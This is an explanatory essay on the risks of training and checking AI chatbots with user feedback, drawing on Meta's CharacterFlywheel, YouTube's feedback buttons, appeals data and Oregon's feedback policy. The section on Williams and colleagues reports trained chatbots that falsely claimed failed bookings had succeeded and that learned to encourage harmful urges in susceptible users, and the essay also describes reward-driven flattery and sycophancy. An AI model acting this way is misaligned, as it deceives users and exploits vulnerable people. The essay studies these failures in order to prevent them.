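In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Nie, Guan and colleagues describe how Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted more people to chat with the characters and to chat more, so user feedback should have suited this model better than it would suit a chatbot that gives advice about benefits.

The main reward came from a preference model, which learned from trained annotators who compared pairs of responses. Nie and colleagues also built models that predicted users' behaviour, such as whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes or press thumbs up. In a small study, the predictions for these two signals agreed closely with the preference model about which versions were better. Even so, Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user signals were unsuitable for direct training, for four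 reasons:

- **Delayed ratings.** Users often skipped the thumbs up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions.
- **Friendly endings.** Users typically pressed thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the signal rewarded flattery.
- **Uneven ratios.** The ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down varied greatly between tasks, such as romantic role-play and making images. If nine in ten ratings of role-play are positive, a model can predict most of them by recognising role-play, without judging the answer.
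- **Earlier mood.** The predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little on the latest response.

The agreement in the small study did not reveal these problems because the two models compared whole versions. A signal can correctly identify which of two versions is better on average and still reward the wrong answer in a particular conversation.

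Training too hard on a preference model can also fail, as happened with version 12. A reward model trained on users' conversations rated version 12's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 percent for successful versions. A reward model trained on internal conversations rated them higher only 43.7 percent of the time. In a week-long live test, the number of people chatting barely changed, but those who did chat were 2.9 percent less engaged.

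Nie and colleagues also found that a chatbot can pick up habits from its previous versions even when training does not reward them. They hid emojis from the reward model so that it could not favour them, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. The model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations it trained on. In real conversations, previous versions of the chatbot wrote many of those messages.

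### Manipulating the users who allow it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues explored a more serious risk in an earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned it, so the trained chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, people told the chatbot about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Only 2 percent of them rewarded it for encouraging the urge, but the trained chatbot learned to recognise and encourage those users while responding appropriately to the others.

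Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking scenario the chatbot switched from lying to discouraging people from booking at all. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, they showed no difference from the original model.

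The main weakness is that all the users were simulated. Their descriptions also suggested which of them were gullible, though the results held when the researchers removed these hints.

Later research with real users gives partial support. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often, a much milder problem, but Han and colleagues measured averages, which could hide different treatment of a small group of users. *Who's in Charge?* tested a standard preference model, of the kind used to train Claude, on 360 invented conversations that invited harmful replies, such as telling a user what to do about a relationship. Choosing the model's highest-scored response from as many as 32 barely changed the share of harmful replies. Users' raw thumbs ratings had favoured conversations of this kind, so a preference model trained for honesty and harmlessness seems safer than the ratings alone, though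 it did not discourage harmful replies.

Replacing users with an automated judge does not necessarily solve the problem. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), if the judge's instructions equate being supportive with validating people or avoiding conflict, training can amplify those behaviors into sycophancy.

### Buttons that barely change anything

Feedback can also have too little effect. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls for rejecting a recommended video. More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups, and pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the group, or none in the control group. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected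 ones.

Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations, and removing the video from the watch history prevented 29 percent. "Dislike" prevented 12 percent and "Not interested" 11 percent.

YouTube responded that its controls do not block whole topics, because that could create echo chambers. This policy is reasonable, but users can't tell from "Not interested" that YouTube may apply it to only a single video. The figures are for 2022, and YouTube may have changed its recommendations since.

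People who see no result may stop giving feedback. FINOS's *Human Feedback Loop for AI Systems*, guidance for financial institutions, warns that a lasting fall in participation can make the remaining feedback unrepresentative. It recommends tracking how many people respond and telling them what their feedback has changed. An operator that ignored most of its feedback and later trained on it would be learning from the people who had kept responding.

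### Retraining on successful appeals

Successful appeals look like better training data than thumbs, because a reviewer has examined each case. But they come only from people who appealed.

The agency in the earlier example made 100,000 refusals, 5,000 of them wrong, and reviewers correctly reversed 900. If it retrained its model on these cases, changing the label to "approve" wherever an appeal succeeded, the other 4,100 wrong refusals would stay in the data as examples of good decisions. The same thing happened with the Dutch monitoring list, where old suspicions became training data for new risk models.

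The effect is worse if some groups appeal more than others. Suppose the refusals are split equally between two regions, and that 40 percent of wrongly refused people appeal in the first region, which has advice centres, but only 4 percent in the second. Reviewers grant 90 percent of these appeals. Assume, generously, that retraining prevents one future error for each correction, and that the agency then handles the same number of similar cases:

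| | First region | Second region | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals before retraining | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Corrected through appeals | 900 | 90 | 990 |
| Wrong refusals after retraining | 1,600 | 2,410 | 4,010 |
| Corrected through appeals next time | 576 | 87 | 663 |

Successful appeals fall by a third, but errors fall by only a fifth, so an agency that looked only at appeals would overestimate its progress. Almost all the improvement is in the first region. The second region would benefit more if its errors had the same causes as those in the first, but the agency could not tell from appeals alone whether they did.

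Some successful appeals should not change the model. Elena, the invented loan applicant, won because her file listed a debt she had already paid. If the lender relabelled her case "approve" but left the old debt in the data, it would teach the model to approve people who still owe the money. The lender should correct her file and leave the model unchanged. If an appeal succeeded because the rule was wrong, as with the averaged wages in Michigan, the organisation should change the rule instead of hoping that the model learns the change from examples.

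A lender that trains its model on granted appeals teaches it to predict what reviewers will approve rather than who will repay. Those predictions are useful only if reviewers are good at judging which borrowers will repay.

### Keeping an audit sample out of training

An operator can check its system with an audit sample that it never uses for training. The evidence for this is indirect, but it suggests what the sample needs.

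Nie and colleagues tested their chatbot on conversations they had not used for training, and version 12 still looked excellent on one measure. That measure was misleading because the scores came from a reward model trained on users' conversations, and a model of the same kind had helped to train the chatbot. Version 12 did not look excellent when scored by a reward model trained on internal conversations, or in the live test. The audit sample therefore needs a judge outside the feedback loop, such as a reviewer who checks answers against the benefits rules without seeing the ratings.

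The check must also cover the relevant fault. OpenAI's tests before it released the GPT-4o update, for example, did not measure sycophancy. A random sample includes few people from small groups, such as the susceptible 2 percent of users in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, so the operator would also need to sample extra conversations on subjects such as health and self-harm.

If the agency with two regions sampled 1,000 refusals after retraining, it would find about 16 errors from the first region and 24 from the second, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In a sample of 5,000, it would find about 80 and 120, which would be fairly convincing evidence of a real difference. Reviewing 5,000 cases at 20 minutes each would take one reviewer roughly a working year.

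### Using ratings to rank

After version 12 failed, Nie and colleagues stopped using user signals as a direct reward. Instead, they predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up, and used these predictions as additional scores when ranking candidate responses to the same message. They also decided that a reward model should prefer a new version's responses no more than 65 percent of the time, and ideally about 60 percent. Versions 13 to 15 again increased engagement. Because they made both changes at once, the results can't show how much the ranking contributed.

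Ranking limits the damage because it can only choose among responses the model already writes. But the top-ranked responses then became training examples, so users' ratings still influenced the next version, only less strongly. Han and colleagues also trained their chatbot on the top-ranked of four responses, but they repeated the process for about 10,000 steps, and the chatbot still learned to say goodbye. An operator that trains on top-ranked responses therefore has to limit how often it does so.

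Using ratings to compare finished versions of a system is safer than training on them, as long as nobody has trained those versions on the ratings. Han and colleagues suggest blocking any release with a low predicted heart score, but only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. The GPT-4o update would have passed a test based on ratings alone.

### Giving reports to a person

The State of Oregon adopted a policy in June 2026 that calls for a simple feedback form. Users press thumbs up or down, and after a thumbs down they choose a category (wrong, incomplete, unsafe, unclear or other). They can add a description, screenshots and an email address. The product owner (the person responsible for the tool) or a delegate must regularly review the reports and sort them by severity.

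Oregon's policy includes no evidence that this works, and the GPT-4o case only partly supports it. Human testers noticed something that the measurements had missed, and user feedback after the release helped OpenAI identify the problem within two days. But the testers' doubts did not stop the release. Whoever reads the reports therefore needs the authority to delay or withdraw a version, and the policy does not mention that authority.

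Making someone responsible for feedback also doesn't give them time to review it. A chatbot that gave a million answers a month and received thumbs down at the rate in the earlier example would generate 8,000 reports a month. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 667 hours, or about five full-time staff. A single product owner could read every report marked "unsafe" and a random sample of the others, and would need to record which reports nobody had read.
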